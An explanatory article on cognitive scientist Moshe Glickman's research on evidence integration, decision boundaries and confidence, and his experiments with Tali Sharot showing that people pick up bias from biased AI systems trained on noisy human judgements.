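# Moshe Glickman: his research on human decisions and on how AI changes them

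## Glickman's career and the ideas his research starts from

Moshe Glickman is a cognitive scientist who studies how people make decisions and how contact with artificial intelligence (AI) changes their judgement. His best-known work, published with the neuroscientist Tali Sharot in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, is a set of experiments in which people who interacted with a biased AI system became more biased. Glickman did that work as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London (UCL). He is now an assistant professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where he studied as an undergraduate.

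### From Tel Aviv to London and back

Glickman's first degree was in psychology and mathematics, useful preparation for the next decade, which he spent fitting mathematical models to people's choices. He then took a master's degree and a PhD at Tel Aviv University in the lab of Marius Usher, according to *Dr. Moshe Glickman*, a biography from the Affective Brain Lab, the London group he later joined. Tel Aviv's Faculty of Social Sciences awarded him a scholarship as a master's student in 2014 and others as a doctoral student in 2017, 2018 and 2019. The university also named him among its top 100 teaching assistants four times, and in 2020 he won its Rector's award for teaching.

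Most of his papers from those years are about how people weigh options. In 2018 he, Konstantinos Tsetsos and Usher published a study of the role of attention in framing effects, where the wording of a choice changes what people pick. Two papers in 2019 were about choices between sequences of numbers and how preferences form when the options are gambles. None of these papers has AI in its title.

In 2020 Glickman won a Rothschild fellowship, a postdoctoral award that lets young scholars from Israel work at universities abroad. The foundation Yad Hanadiv gives up to 23 of these fellowships a year across all fields. Its managers wrote in *2021 Rothschild Fellows* (2021) that the pandemic had kept some of the 2020 fellows from reaching their destinations at all. Glickman did reach London, but perhaps not straight away. The October 2020 preprint *Evidence integration and decision-confidence are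 modulated by stimulus consistency*, by Glickman, Moran and Usher (2020), still listed Tel Aviv as his only affiliation, though affiliations often lag behind moves.

At UCL he joined Sharot's Affective Brain Lab. The lab is part of UCL's psychology department and the Max Planck UCL Centre for Computational Psychiatry and Ageing Research, and is also based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the Centre's *Affective Brain Group*. In the lab, Glickman studied how AI affects human thinking and how to use machine learning, meaning programs that find patterns in data, to look for biases in decision-making that psychologists had not yet identified.

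By March 2025 he was presenting the first of these at Tel Aviv University, his old university. The university's notice for the talk, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional & social judgments* (2025), described him as a UCL research fellow and gave the project's size as 1,401 participants. On 30 June 2025, the Affective Brain Lab announced in *Congratulations* (2025) that he had accepted an assistant professorship at Bar-Ilan.

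Bar-Ilan University's staff page *Dr. Moshe Glickman*, last updated on 20 January 2026, lists human–AI interaction first among his research interests, followed by computational models of decisions and biases in judgement. It also lists evidence integration and confidence, which he studied at Tel Aviv. He teaches three graduate courses, on decision-making, machine learning for psychologists and the analysis of behaviour in organisations. His one undergraduate course, "The Impact of Interaction with Artificial Intelligence on Human Cognition", covers his best-known subject.

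The research Glickman has published since the appointment still comes from London. In January 2026, the newest paper in Bar-Ilan's selection of his work was the 2025 study with Sharot. Another paper, published in September 2025, lists only UCL affiliations for him.

### Risk and information: the other work at UCL

In that September paper, *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) investigated why small risks sometimes grow into large ones. The study did not involve AI. In virtual-reality headsets, 160 people went up a virtual tower, where a plank stuck out several hundred feet above the street. A real plank lay on the laboratory floor beneath them. Each person had 15 turns of 20 seconds and could walk as far along the plank as they liked, or not at all. Before each turn they rated their anxiety and their excitement from 0 to 10.

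People went further as the turns went by, while their anxiety and excitement faded. The researchers calculated how fast each person's distance rose and each emotion fell, then compared these rates across people. Those whose feelings faded faster also increased their risk faster. Initial anxiety made no detectable difference; the data were about 25 times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. The link between fading emotion and risk is small. Judging by the correlations, the decline in anxiety accounts for about 6% of the variation in how quickly people increased their risk, and the decline in excitement for about 3%.

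A control experiment ruled out better balance as the reason people walked further along the virtual plank. With the plank at ground level, 29 of 30 people walked to the end on their first try, compared with only 8 of 159 at height. People may instead have gradually learned that nothing bad happens on a virtual plank, which could have both calmed them and led them to walk further. Haj-Ali and colleagues accept that their result is a correlation and that a third factor could explain it. They also note that people who know they are safe may get used to the height faster than they would on a real ledge.

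The second paper is about when people choose to tell others something. Vellani, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *Three diverse motives for information sharing*, had participants look at the value of some stocks that supposedly belonged to another player. The participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much they wanted that player to see the value. Three things varied: whether the news was good or bad, how uncertain the other player was, and whether that player could use the information to change the portfolio. For each participant the researchers then fitted an equation of this form:

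decision to share = β₀ + β₁ × uncertainty + β₂ × usefulness + β₃ × good news

Each β is a weight that measures how much that consideration influenced that person. All three weights were positive on average, both in the first experiment (114 people) and in a preregistered replication (102 people). Usefulness had the largest weight. The same equation described when people wanted information for themselves, although they gave usefulness more weight for themselves than on a stranger's behalf.

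Participants fell into three groups, caring mainly about usefulness, uncertainty, or good news that the other player was already fairly sure of. Just over 60% were in matching groups when choosing for themselves and for someone else, compared with the third expected by chance. Vellani and colleagues conclude from this that people decide what to tell others by putting themselves in the other person's place. The evidence that individuals keep the same priorities across the two tasks is strong for uncertainty but weaker for usefulness, where the correlation was clear only in the larger replication. The other players did not exist, so the study provides evidence about how people treat an anonymous stranger in an invented market, but little evidence about what a doctor tells a patient.

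### Evidence, boundaries, errors and confidence

Glickman has studied how people weigh several considerations and combine them into one choice since his doctoral years. His research then looked at how people add up considerations that arrive one after another, as they do for a judge hearing a civil dispute.

Suppose the judge gives each witness a score, positive if the testimony favours the claimant and negative if it favours the defendant, and further from zero the stronger the testimony is. Four witnesses score +2, −1, +3 and +1, so the judge's running total goes 2, 1, 4, 5. Adding up successive pieces of evidence for and against the options before choosing is called evidence integration. Glickman and colleagues describe it as "a normative algorithm for choosing between alternatives with noisy evidence", meaning that people ought to decide this way when no single piece of evidence is reliable.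 If different witnesses' mistakes point in different directions, they partly cancel in the total, while any truth in the testimony adds up.

The judge also has to stop at some point, and the decision boundary is the amount of accumulated evidence at which a person stops and chooses. With a boundary of 5 in either direction, this judge finds for the claimant after the fourth witness. With a boundary of 4, the case ends after the third, and with a boundary of 2, it ends after the first, before the judge has heard anything for the defendant. A lower boundary makes decisions faster but less accurate. Psychologists call mathematical versions of this idea sequential sampling models, and Glickman uses them regularly. Their weakness is that researchers can't observe a boundary directly and have to infer it from which option a person chose and how long the choice took.

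Scoring can go wrong in two ways. Noise is random error, which scatters judgements without pushing them in one direction. Bias is systematic error, so that judgements lean in one direction on average. Take a judge who misjudges every witness by one point, as often too high as too low, and a second judge who is only ever half a point out but always in the claimant's favour. On any single witness the second judge is the more accurate. Over a long case this reverses, because random errors partly cancel and constant ones do not:

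| Witnesses heard | Typical error in the noisy judge's total | Error in the biased judge's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |

The noisy judge's error grows with the square root of the number of witnesses if the mistakes are independent, while the biased judge's error grows in proportion to the number of witnesses. More evidence helps the noisy judge, because the true total normally grows faster than the error. It doesn't help the biased judge, who keeps overrating the claimant by half a point per witness.

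Bias can also arise outside the scoring. A judge who starts the case with one point of sympathy for the claimant, and then scores the four witnesses correctly, has totals of 3, 2 and 5 and reaches the boundary one witness early. A judge who starts from zero but needs only 4 points to find for the claimant, and 5 to find for the defendant, also decides one witness early. To an observer, both look much the same as a judge who misreads testimony, and one of the main purposes of the models is to tell these biases apart.

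Confidence is how sure a person is that a choice they just made is correct. It can differ from accuracy, since a judge who gets seven cases in ten right may feel certain about all ten. Confidence is also hard to explain with the simple model. If the judge always stops on reaching 5, the total is about the same at the end of every case, yet the judge feels much surer of some verdicts than others. Confidence must therefore depend on something besides the total, perhaps how long the case took or how well the witnesses agreed. Glickman and colleagues varied how consistent the evidence was from one moment to the next and found that agreement does affect confidence.

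## How people add up evidence and judge their own certainty

Glickman and colleagues' study of consistency, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2022, used numbers as evidence. Participants watched pairs of two-digit numbers, one on the left of a screen and one on the right, with a new pair every half second. The numbers on one side came from a distribution with a higher average, and participants had to work out which side that was. They answered whenever they felt ready, which ended the trial.

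Each pair is a piece of evidence. If 44 appears on the left and 25 on the right, the pair favors the left by 19 points. A pair with 32 on the left and 87 on the right favors the right by 55. In the easier trials, the two averages were 52 and 44, and the numbers varied so much around them (a standard deviation of 10) that a single pair favored the correct side only about 71% of the time. In the harder trials, with averages of 52 and 48, this fell to about 61%.

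Experiment 1 had 27 participants, who completed 500 trials each. Glickman and Usher had already used these data in one of their 2019 papers. Experiment 2 had 30 participants, who completed 480 trials each. They saw pairs of bars instead of numbers, at five pairs a second, and also rated their confidence in every choice.

### Finding the decision boundary

People might do this task without adding up the numbers. They could wait for the first number above 70 and choose its side, or wait for the first pair that differs by more than 20. They could also keep a running total but stop at an arbitrary moment. Under any of these rules, slower choices should come with more accumulated evidence, because the total tends to grow in favour of the correct side as more numbers appear, and its size doesn't determine when the person stops.

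Glickman and colleagues instead found that the longer people took to choose, the less evidence had built up by the time they chose. It fell by about 3 points with each extra pair of numbers. The fall was less steep with the bars but still clear.

This suggests that the decision boundary comes down as a person watches. It doesn't give the boundary's exact shape, because people also make random errors as they add, and those errors build up over a trial and distort the averages. The usual solution is to assume that the boundary follows a particular formula and fit that formula to the data, but then the answer depends partly on the formula. Glickman, Moran and Usher devised a method that assumes no shape, which they named the decision classification boundary. It has four steps:

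1. For every trial, work out the running total of evidence after each pair. The researchers know exactly what was on the screen, so this involves no guesswork.
2. Label each of those moments with what the participant did: chose left, chose right or kept watching.
3. Take all the trials that were still going at, say, the fifth pair, and find the total that best separates the moments when the participant chose from the moments when they kept watching. If someone usually stopped at totals above 60 and usually carried on below 60, their boundary at the fifth pair is about 60. The researchers did this with linear discriminant analysis, a standard technique for drawing the line that best separates groups of data points.
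4. Do the same for every other moment and join the results into a curve.

To check the method, the researchers simulated 10,000 decisions with a boundary they had set. The curve came close to the true boundary, whether that boundary was level or fell over time. When they simulated people who use the cut-off rules, the three groups of moments overlapped too much for any line to separate them properly. The real participants' data did separate, which is further evidence against the cut-off rules.

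In both experiments the boundary fell with time, so people needed less evidence the longer they had been watching. This is sensible when some trials are easy and others hard, because a trial with no clear leader after ten pairs is probably hard, and waiting longer will gain little. As expected, people with higher boundaries took longer on average (correlations of 0.96 and 0.80). Boundary height was less strongly correlated with accuracy (0.41 and 0.29), and only the 0.41 correlation was statistically significant.

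### The consistency bias

Glickman and colleagues then looked at whether people add up the evidence correctly. For example, two streams of four samples might be 2, 3, 1, 4 and 6, −1, 8, −3, where positive numbers favour the left. Both total 10, so someone who adds perfectly should treat them alike. But all four samples in the first stream favour the left, compared with only two in the second. The researchers measured this consistency by taking the difference between the number of samples favouring each side and dividing it by the total number of samples, which gives (4 − 0)/4 = 1 for the first stream and (2 − 2)/4 = 0 for the second.

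With the total evidence held constant statistically, more consistent evidence made people faster and more accurate. It also made them more confident in experiment 2, the only one of the two that measured confidence. In that experiment, consistency predicted confidence about as well as the total did (standardised weights of 0.15 and 0.13). For accuracy with the numbers, consistency mattered much less than the total (0.26 and 1.72).

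The explanation that Glickman and colleagues favour is a consistency bias, meaning that people give a piece of evidence more weight when it points the same way as the piece before it. Their rule is:

weighted evidence = evidence + (direction × θ × i)

The direction is +1 if the sample favours the left and −1 if it favours the right. θ (theta) is the strength of the person's bias. The counter i is 0 for the first sample, goes up by one with each further sample in the same direction, and returns to 0 when the evidence changes direction. With θ = 2, the two streams come out like this:

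| Sample | Consistent stream | i | Weighted | Mixed stream | i | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 10 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | 10 | | 22 | 10 | | 10 |

For any θ, the consistent stream totals 10 + 6θ and the mixed stream stays at 10. A person with a boundary of 20 would choose after the fourth sample of the consistent stream but keep watching the mixed one. A θ of 2 is realistic, since the average estimate in experiment 1 was 2.26. But the effect looks larger here than in the experiment because the example's samples are small. The experiment's pairs of numbers differed by about 12 on average.

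The researchers compared this rule with three others. In the first, people add up the evidence without bias. In the second, called selective integration, they give more weight to the larger number in each pair. In the third, they give more weight to evidence that favors whichever side is ahead in their running total. The consistency rule fitted best in both experiments, even after a penalty for complexity. In a separate analysis that combined the rule with the new boundary method, the estimated bias was above zero for 81% of participants in experiment 1 and 90% in experiment 2.

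Glickman and colleagues call this a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, except that it operates before the person has decided. The name is a little awkward, because people seem to favour evidence that agrees with the last few samples, even when those samples go against the side that is ahead. A rule in which people favour the side that is ahead would be closer to ordinary confirmation bias, but it fitted the data less well. The researchers leave it to future studies to test whether the same people are prone to both biases.

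### Testing the bias with the total held fixed

A weakness of the first two experiments was that participants decided when each trial ended, so they partly determined how consistent its evidence was. In experiments 3 and 4, everyone saw eight samples per trial before answering.

Experiment 3 again used pairs of numbers. Each set appeared in two versions, with the same numbers on each side but in different pairings. For example, suppose the left has 60 and 50 and the right has 55 and 40. If 60 is paired with 55 and 50 with 40, the left wins both pairs, by 5 and 10. If 60 is paired with 40 and 50 with 55, the left wins one pair by 20 and the right wins the other by 5. The left is 15 ahead overall in both cases. In the consistent version, seven of the eight pairs favoured the side with the higher average, and in the inconsistent version only four did. The experiment had 23 participants, although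 the charted results cover 22.

In experiment 4, 25 people recruited online saw eight clouds of red and blue dots and judged whether they had seen more red or more blue in total. Each cloud lasted 80 milliseconds, so the whole trial took under two-thirds of a second. Again, either seven of the eight clouds favoured one colour or four favoured each.

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the advantage of consistent over inconsistent trials. The last column is for the confidence gap, or how much more confident people were when they were right than when they were wrong.

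| Task | Accuracy (percentage points) | Confidence (% of scale) | Confidence gap (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, easy | 6 to 13 | 7 to 14 | 5 to 16 |
| Numbers, hard | 11 to 20 | 4 to 10 | 2 to 11 |
| Dots, easy | 12 to 18 | 11 to 19 | 10 to 29 |
| Dots, hard | 22 to 31 | 11 to 19 | 9 to 27 |

These effects are large for a change that leaves the total the same. Consistent evidence raised people's confidence when they were right but had no detectable effect on it when they were wrong, so their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This is the most surprising of the effects, because consistent evidence might have been expected to make people surer of their mistakes too.

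The consistency rule again fitted better than its rivals, but people may simply have counted which side won more samples. Someone who did this, ignoring the size of the differences, would do well at seven against one and have to guess at four against four. The model comparison did not include a pure counting rule. Counting can't fully explain the results, because in the first two experiments the total predicted accuracy separately from consistency, but it could be part of the explanation. The best evidence that runs matter is that accuracy in experiment 3 also varied with the longest unbroken run of samples favouring the correct side. The stronger this relationship was, the more clearly the consistency rule outperformed selective integration.

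### Why a biased adder can do better

A rule that distorts the evidence makes decisions slightly worse when a person adds reliably, but it can improve them when the adding is noisy. In simulations with little internal noise, unbiased adding gave the correct answer 79% of the time and biased adding 77%. With a lot of noise, unbiased adding fell to 64% and biased adding to 72%.

The reason is that pairs that agree usually point to the correct side. In the easier trials with numbers, two pairs in a row both point to the correct side about 51% of the time and both point to the wrong side about 8% of the time. The extra weight for agreement therefore goes mostly to the correct side and moves the total further from zero, so a random slip is less likely to change the answer. In the consistent stream from before, a slip of −12 in the adding turns the true total of 10 into −2, which gives the wrong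 answer. The same slip turns the weighted total of 22 into 10, which still gives the correct answer.

This shows that the bias could be useful, but not that its usefulness is why people have it. If it is, people should rely on consistency more when their adding gets noisier, for instance when they do a second task at the same time. Glickman and colleagues suggest this test but did not run it. The argument also depends on the samples being independent, as they were in the simulations. Two witnesses who discussed the case beforehand may agree whether or not they are right, and a judge who gives the second one extra weight is counting much of the same evidence twice. The researchers warn that the bias may lead to mistaken legal decisions.

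The boundary method has limits. It uses the evidence on the screen, not the noisy version in the participant's head, so it works only when the evidence varies a lot compared with the noise. It becomes unreliable if samples arrive so fast that the visual system blends them, which makes it hard to use with the moving-dot displays common in this field. It can also show that people add up evidence in a biased way without showing how, so the researchers needed the model comparisons too. Each of the four experiments had 30 people or fewer, most of them students at Tel Aviv University, though the effect appeared in all four and each person in the first two made hundreds of choices.

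### Attention and risk

Attention can also give some evidence more weight than it deserves. Earlier experiments had found that people asked to pick the better of two streams of numbers tend to pick the more variable one, but people asked to reject the worse stream tend to reject the more variable one too, although it can't be both better and worse. Perhaps people look for high numbers when choosing what to accept and low numbers when choosing what to reject, and a variable stream has plenty of both. Glickman, Tsetsos and Usher (2018), in *Attentional Selection Mediates Framing and Risk-Bias Effects*, tested this with the dot-probe technique, in which people's responses to a briefly flashed dot reveal where their attention is. People choosing between streams of payoffs attended more to the values that matched their goal, and how strongly they did so was related to their attitude to risk. *Selective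 Integration*, a review by Usher, Tsetsos, Glickman and colleagues, uses the same idea to explain several other odd patterns of choice. The selective integration model, which came second to the consistency rule in the first two experiments of the 2022 study, is also based on this idea.

Choosing between gambles involves weighing both the amounts of money and the chances of winning them. For example, someone might choose between a 10% chance of $24 and a 50% chance of $6. They could value each gamble as a whole, which makes them worth $2.40 and $3 on average, or compare amount with amount and chance with chance. In *The formation of preference in risky choice*, Glickman, Sharoni and colleagues (2019) tracked the eyes of 31 people over 94 such choices, one of which they later played for real money. People's eyes moved between the amount and the chance of the same gamble more often than between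 the two amounts or the two chances. People who did this more also tended to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff more often (a correlation of 0.57). Models in which people value each gamble as a whole explained both choices and decision times clearly better than models in which they compare amounts and chances separately.

People who looked more at the larger amount also took more risks, with a correlation of 0.58. Looking at a big prize may make a gamble more tempting, or people who like risk may simply look more at big prizes. Le Pelley and Newell (2026), in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, provide some evidence that gaze influences choice. In two experiments with 217 people, they used prompts tied to eye movements to bias where people looked. People valued a guaranteed 100 points the same as a 50% chance of 266 when their gaze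 favoured the gamble, and the same as a 50% chance of 283 when it favoured the safe option. The effect was small, and most of their caution about risk remained wherever they looked.

### Deciding well and knowing when one is right

Someone who always stops gathering evidence when it adds up to 5 can't use that total to tell their good decisions from their bad ones. Rosenbaum, Glickman and colleagues (2022), in *The Cognition/Metacognition Trade-Off*, tested whether stopping at a boundary like this makes confidence a worse guide to accuracy. In three experiments, 102 students did a similar task in two sessions. In the first, they chose when to stop seeing evidence. In the second, the experimenters set the number of samples to match what each student had used in the first. Without a boundary, the totals should vary more from trial to trial, which gives people more information for judging how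 confident to be.

The third experiment, with 50 people, gave the clearest result. They chose correctly 85% of the time in the first session, when they decided when to stop, and 82% in the second, when they didn't. But their confidence separated correct from wrong answers better in the second session. The chance that a randomly picked correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one rose from 69% to 72%, where 50% would mean that confidence is useless. Both differences are small but statistically significant. Practice seems unlikely to explain the improvement, because it should have raised accuracy too, and a control group of 35 people who did the first version twice hardly changed, going from 66% to 67%.

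When the students chose when to stop, their choices again fitted a falling boundary, which Rosenbaum and colleagues regard as a compromise. With such a boundary, slower decisions end at a lower total of evidence, so the time a decision took is a clue to how good it was. The students seem to have used that clue, since they were less confident when they had taken longer. Their confidence also depended on the last sample they saw, part of which may have reached them after they had already decided.

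Later research complicates the comparison between the two sessions. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which people were no more confident after watching for longer, even when the experimenter set the length. One explanation is that people set a private boundary anyway and ignore whatever comes after they reach it. Rosenbaum and colleagues looked for such a boundary in their own data and found no sign of one. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* (2022) gives direct evidence that moving the decision boundary changes a standard score for how well people judge their own accuracy. Two people who are equally good at telling when they are right can therefore get different scores because one is more cautious about when to stop.

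## The experiments on how biased AI makes people more biased

Glickman's experiments on AI reuse a task from his earlier research on how people combine information. In *Abstract Thinking Facilitates Aggregation of Information* (2021), Hadar, Glickman and colleagues asked 60 students at Tel Aviv University to judge a woman's average mood from eight photographs of her face, shown one after another for half a second each. The students marked the average on a slider. The photographs came from a set of 50 in which her expression changes from sad to happy in small steps. The students estimated the average slightly better after answering a chain of "why" questions, which encourage abstract thinking, than after a chain of "how" questions.

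By the time that paper came out, in December 2021, Glickman was at UCL. He and Sharot had started collecting data for their AI study by April 2022, when they raised their participants' pay from £7.50 to £9 an hour. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) went online in December 2024 and appeared in the journal's February 2025 issue. It reports three main experiments, which used faces, moving dots and pictures of financial managers. These had 620 participants, and another 781 people took part in supplementary experiments. All 1,401 came from Prolific, a website where people do studies for pay.

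In the experiment with faces, Glickman and Sharot tested what they call a human–AI feedback loop, in which an AI learns people's biases from its training data and its output then makes people more biased.

### From people to a network

The first 50 participants each judged 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array stayed on the screen for half a second, and the participant answered "more sad" or "more happy". The researchers gave every array a mirror image, so exactly half of the arrays were sadder than the midpoint of the scale. If one array included the face ranked 21st out of 50, its mirror image included the face ranked 30th instead.

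People answered "more sad" 53% of the time, so their bias was 3 percentage points. Most of it came from the first block of trials, where the figure was 57%, compared with 52% in the later blocks. Their answers were also very noisy, and matched the true average only 63% of the time.

The researchers then used the 5,000 answers to train a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to classify images from labelled examples. It passes small filters over a picture to pick out simple patterns, such as edges, and combines these into larger patterns in later layers. Training adjusts the filters so that the network's output matches the labels more closely. When the researchers trained the network on the correct answers, it classified 96% of 300 new arrays correctly. When they trained it on the participants' answers, it classified 65% of the new arrays as sad, so the bias had grown from 3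 percentage points to 15. A second network with a different design gave similar results.

This is bias amplification, where a system's output is more biased than the data it learned from. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier example. In one set of labelled pictures, the cook was twice as likely to be a woman as a man, but a model trained on them was five times as likely to label the cook a woman as a man.

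### Why noisy answers produce a more biased network

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network had amplified the bias because the participants' answers were so noisy. To test this, they trained it on other sets of labels, two of which had the same 3-point bias as the participants' answers but very different amounts of noise.

| Labels used in training | Correct labels | Bias in the labels (points) | Network's bias (points) |
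|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with a small bias added | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a small bias added | 50% | 3 | 50 |

With nearly perfect labels, the network reproduced the bias and no more. With random labels, it called every single array sad.

The arithmetic explains why. Suppose the labels have nothing to do with the faces, but 53% of them are "sad". If the network answers "sad" for a share q of the arrays, the share of labels it matches is:

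0.53 × q + 0.47 × (1 − q) = 0.47 + 0.06 × q

A network that answers "sad" 53% of the time (q = 0.53), matching the proportion in the data, gets about 50.2% of the labels right, while one that always answers "sad" gets 53% right. Since training rewards matching the labels and the faces don't help predict them, the best strategy is to always answer "sad".

The participants' answers did contain some information about the faces, so the network could use the faces to predict them better. But the same logic applies to any array that people find hard. For example, 40% of arrays might look sad, 40% happy and 20% balanced. People might call the sad-looking arrays sad 65% of the time, the balanced ones 53% and the happy-looking ones 41%, which comes to 53% overall. A network that gives the more likely answer for each array would call all the sad-looking and balanced ones sad, or 60% of the total, even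 though people called the balanced ones sad only 53% of the time.

Leino and colleagues prove a version of this for simple data with two classes. When the evidence separates the classes poorly, even the most accurate classifier possible will overuse the more common label, and correcting this makes the classifier less accurate. If three-quarters of cases belong to one class and the two classes' averages are half a standard deviation apart, the best classifier chooses the more common class nearly every time.

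Leino and colleagues also found a cause besides noise. Gradient descent, the usual training method, gives too much weight to weak clues when there are too few examples, which can create a bias even when the labels are evenly split. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) trained networks on pictures with an adjustable artificial bias. Amplification varied with the size of the network, the amount of data and the stage of training, and medium-sized networks amplified least. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show mathematically how a model can learn the features of a majority during training long before those of a small minority, but they consider a general theory of bias amplification "largely open". Their theory also concerns data much more lopsided than a split of 53 to 47. The jump from 3 points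 to 15 is therefore best read as a result for this task and these networks, and other systems could amplify a bias much more or much less.

### From the network back to people

Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays on their own and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more, in six blocks. After each answer, they saw the network's answer to the same array for two seconds and could change their own. The researchers told them that the network's answers came from an AI algorithm trained for the task.

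People changed their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. In a supplementary experiment, people who saw nobody else's answer changed their own on 4% of trials. But taking advice on one array is different from becoming more biased, so Glickman and Sharot mainly looked at people's first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that array. People learned the network's bias, and the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last, with an average of 56.3% over all six.

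They may have had good reason to trust the network, which was right 66% of the time when judged by the true averages, slightly more often than the first group of participants. Glickman and Sharot point out that someone who believes an AI is better than people at a task can rationally learn from it, and will pick up its bias in the process.

The researchers then repeated the chain with people in place of the network. Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays along with the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays alone. They called 54.8% of these sad, not detectably different from the 53% in the answers they had seen. When another 50 people saw the second group's answers, their first answers barely changed, from 50.6% "more sad" at baseline to 51.5%, with no rise from block to block.

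The network learned from 5,000 answers, while each person learned from only 100. To check whether this explained the difference, Glickman and Sharot trained people and the AI on identical data in a supplementary experiment, and the difference remained. The last group in the human chain still had less bias to learn, because only about 55% of the answers they saw were "more sad", compared with 65% of the network's answers.

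The experiment covers only one round of the loop. Nobody trained a second network on the answers of the people who had become more biased, so we don't know whether the bias would keep growing over further rounds. Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but their data only make it plausible and do not demonstrate it. Practice may also counteract such growth, since people who did the task alone lost most of their initial bias as they repeated it.

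### The AI's answers and the label "AI"

People might have learned more from the network because its answers were different or because they knew it was an AI. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot ran two more groups of 50 with false labels. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from another participant. The other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI. (One sentence in the paper's results section wrongly says that this group also saw an AI's answers, but the methods section has it right.)

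| Source of the answers | Label on the answers | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline (points) | Changed answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | Human | 3.9 | 17% |
| Human | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| Human | Human | 0.9 | 11% |

The label had the most effect on whether people changed their answer on the spot. Averaged over the true sources, people switched to an answer labelled "AI" about 32% of the time and to one labelled "human" 14% of the time. The true source made a difference of only about 3 percentage points.

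The true source of the answers affected the bias that people learned more than the label did. Seeing the network's answers instead of people's added about 3.5 points on average, while the label "AI" added about 2. The label's effect was not statistically significant over the whole experiment, but it grew from block to block. The group that saw human answers labelled "AI" ended up answering "more sad" 54.6% of the time, close to the 54.8% in the answers they saw, so the label alone was enough to make people pick up a small human bias that they otherwise ignored.

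The network's answers were more biased than people's and probably more consistent, and this design can't show which difference made its answers easier to learn from.

### Accurate, biased and noisy algorithms

The second experiment separated bias from noise. On each trial, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. The true figure ranged from 6% to 96% and averaged 50%. After 30 trials alone, each person did 30 trials with each of three algorithms, in an order that varied between people:

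- The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage.
- The biased algorithm gave answers that were too high, by 25 points on average.
- The noisy algorithm made random errors in both directions, also of about 25 points on average.

People gave their own estimate first. Then, before seeing the algorithm's answer, they decided how much weight their estimate should get in a joint answer. For example, if someone estimated 53%, gave this a weight of 40%, and the algorithm then answered 73%, the joint answer was 0.4 × 53 + 0.6 × 73 = 65%. This order forced people to rely on their general opinion of the algorithm and prevented them from copying its answer.

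The researchers measured AI-induced bias, the change in a person's own bias relative to baseline. On their own, people overestimated the percentage by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. With the biased algorithm they overestimated it by 2.7 points, so the AI-induced bias was about 2 points. Neither the accurate nor the noisy algorithm had a detectable effect on bias. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their AI-induced bias averaged 5 points and grew by about a point per block. The average was a fifth of the algorithm's own bias, but these people had only 150 trials.

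The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error, ignoring its direction, from 15.0 points to 13.5. In a separate follow-up with 50 people, the error fell by 3.6 points over five blocks. So the experiment is as much evidence that accurate AI can improve people's judgement as that biased AI can harm it.

The biased algorithm did not measurably increase people's average error, which was 14.7 points. A 2-point shift is hard to detect when a typical estimate is already off by about 15. The shift would matter more if someone averaged many people's estimates, because a shared bias would not cancel out.

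After the last trial, people rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate one just over a point higher than either the biased or the noisy one. Glickman and Sharot found that the biased algorithm had actually increased people's bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy, and they conclude that people underestimated the biased algorithm's influence. This comparison is a little shaky, since there is no obvious way to equate a point of bias with a point of accuracy. One of their two methods also divides by people's baseline bias, which was close to zero on average, so the ratios are unstable. A simpler comparison also suggests that people were unaware of the biased algorithm's effect on them, because they rated it and the noisy algorithm as about equally influential, although only the biased one had pushed their estimates to one side.

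The researchers hard-coded the three algorithms, writing rules for their answers instead of training them on data. This let the researchers give the biased and noisy algorithms errors of almost the same size. The experiment therefore tests only how people pick up bias from an algorithm, not how the algorithm became biased.

### Pictures of financial managers

In the third experiment, Glickman and Sharot used a real product, Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. They asked it for colour photos of a financial manager. Thirty people sorted the 100 images by race and gender, and by majority vote 85 of them showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up only 44% of financial managers.

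The 100 participants first saw 100 sets of six real faces, with one man and one woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black). In each set, they clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then looked at the Stable Diffusion images, three at a time for a second and a half, over 100 trials. The other half looked at fractals, which are abstract repeating patterns. Finally, everyone did the first task again.

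| Group | White men chosen before | White men chosen after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Stable Diffusion images | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The difference between the two changes is 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 13, so the effect is real but could be very small or quite large. A supplementary experiment with a slightly different task found the same effect. People in both groups already chose White men much more often than the one time in six expected from random clicking.

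"Bias" is harder to define here than with faces or dots, because no answer is strictly correct. Glickman and Sharot use job statistics to argue that a White man is not the best guess. That seems reasonable for the United States, where most financial managers are women, but the best guess depends on which country a participant has in mind.

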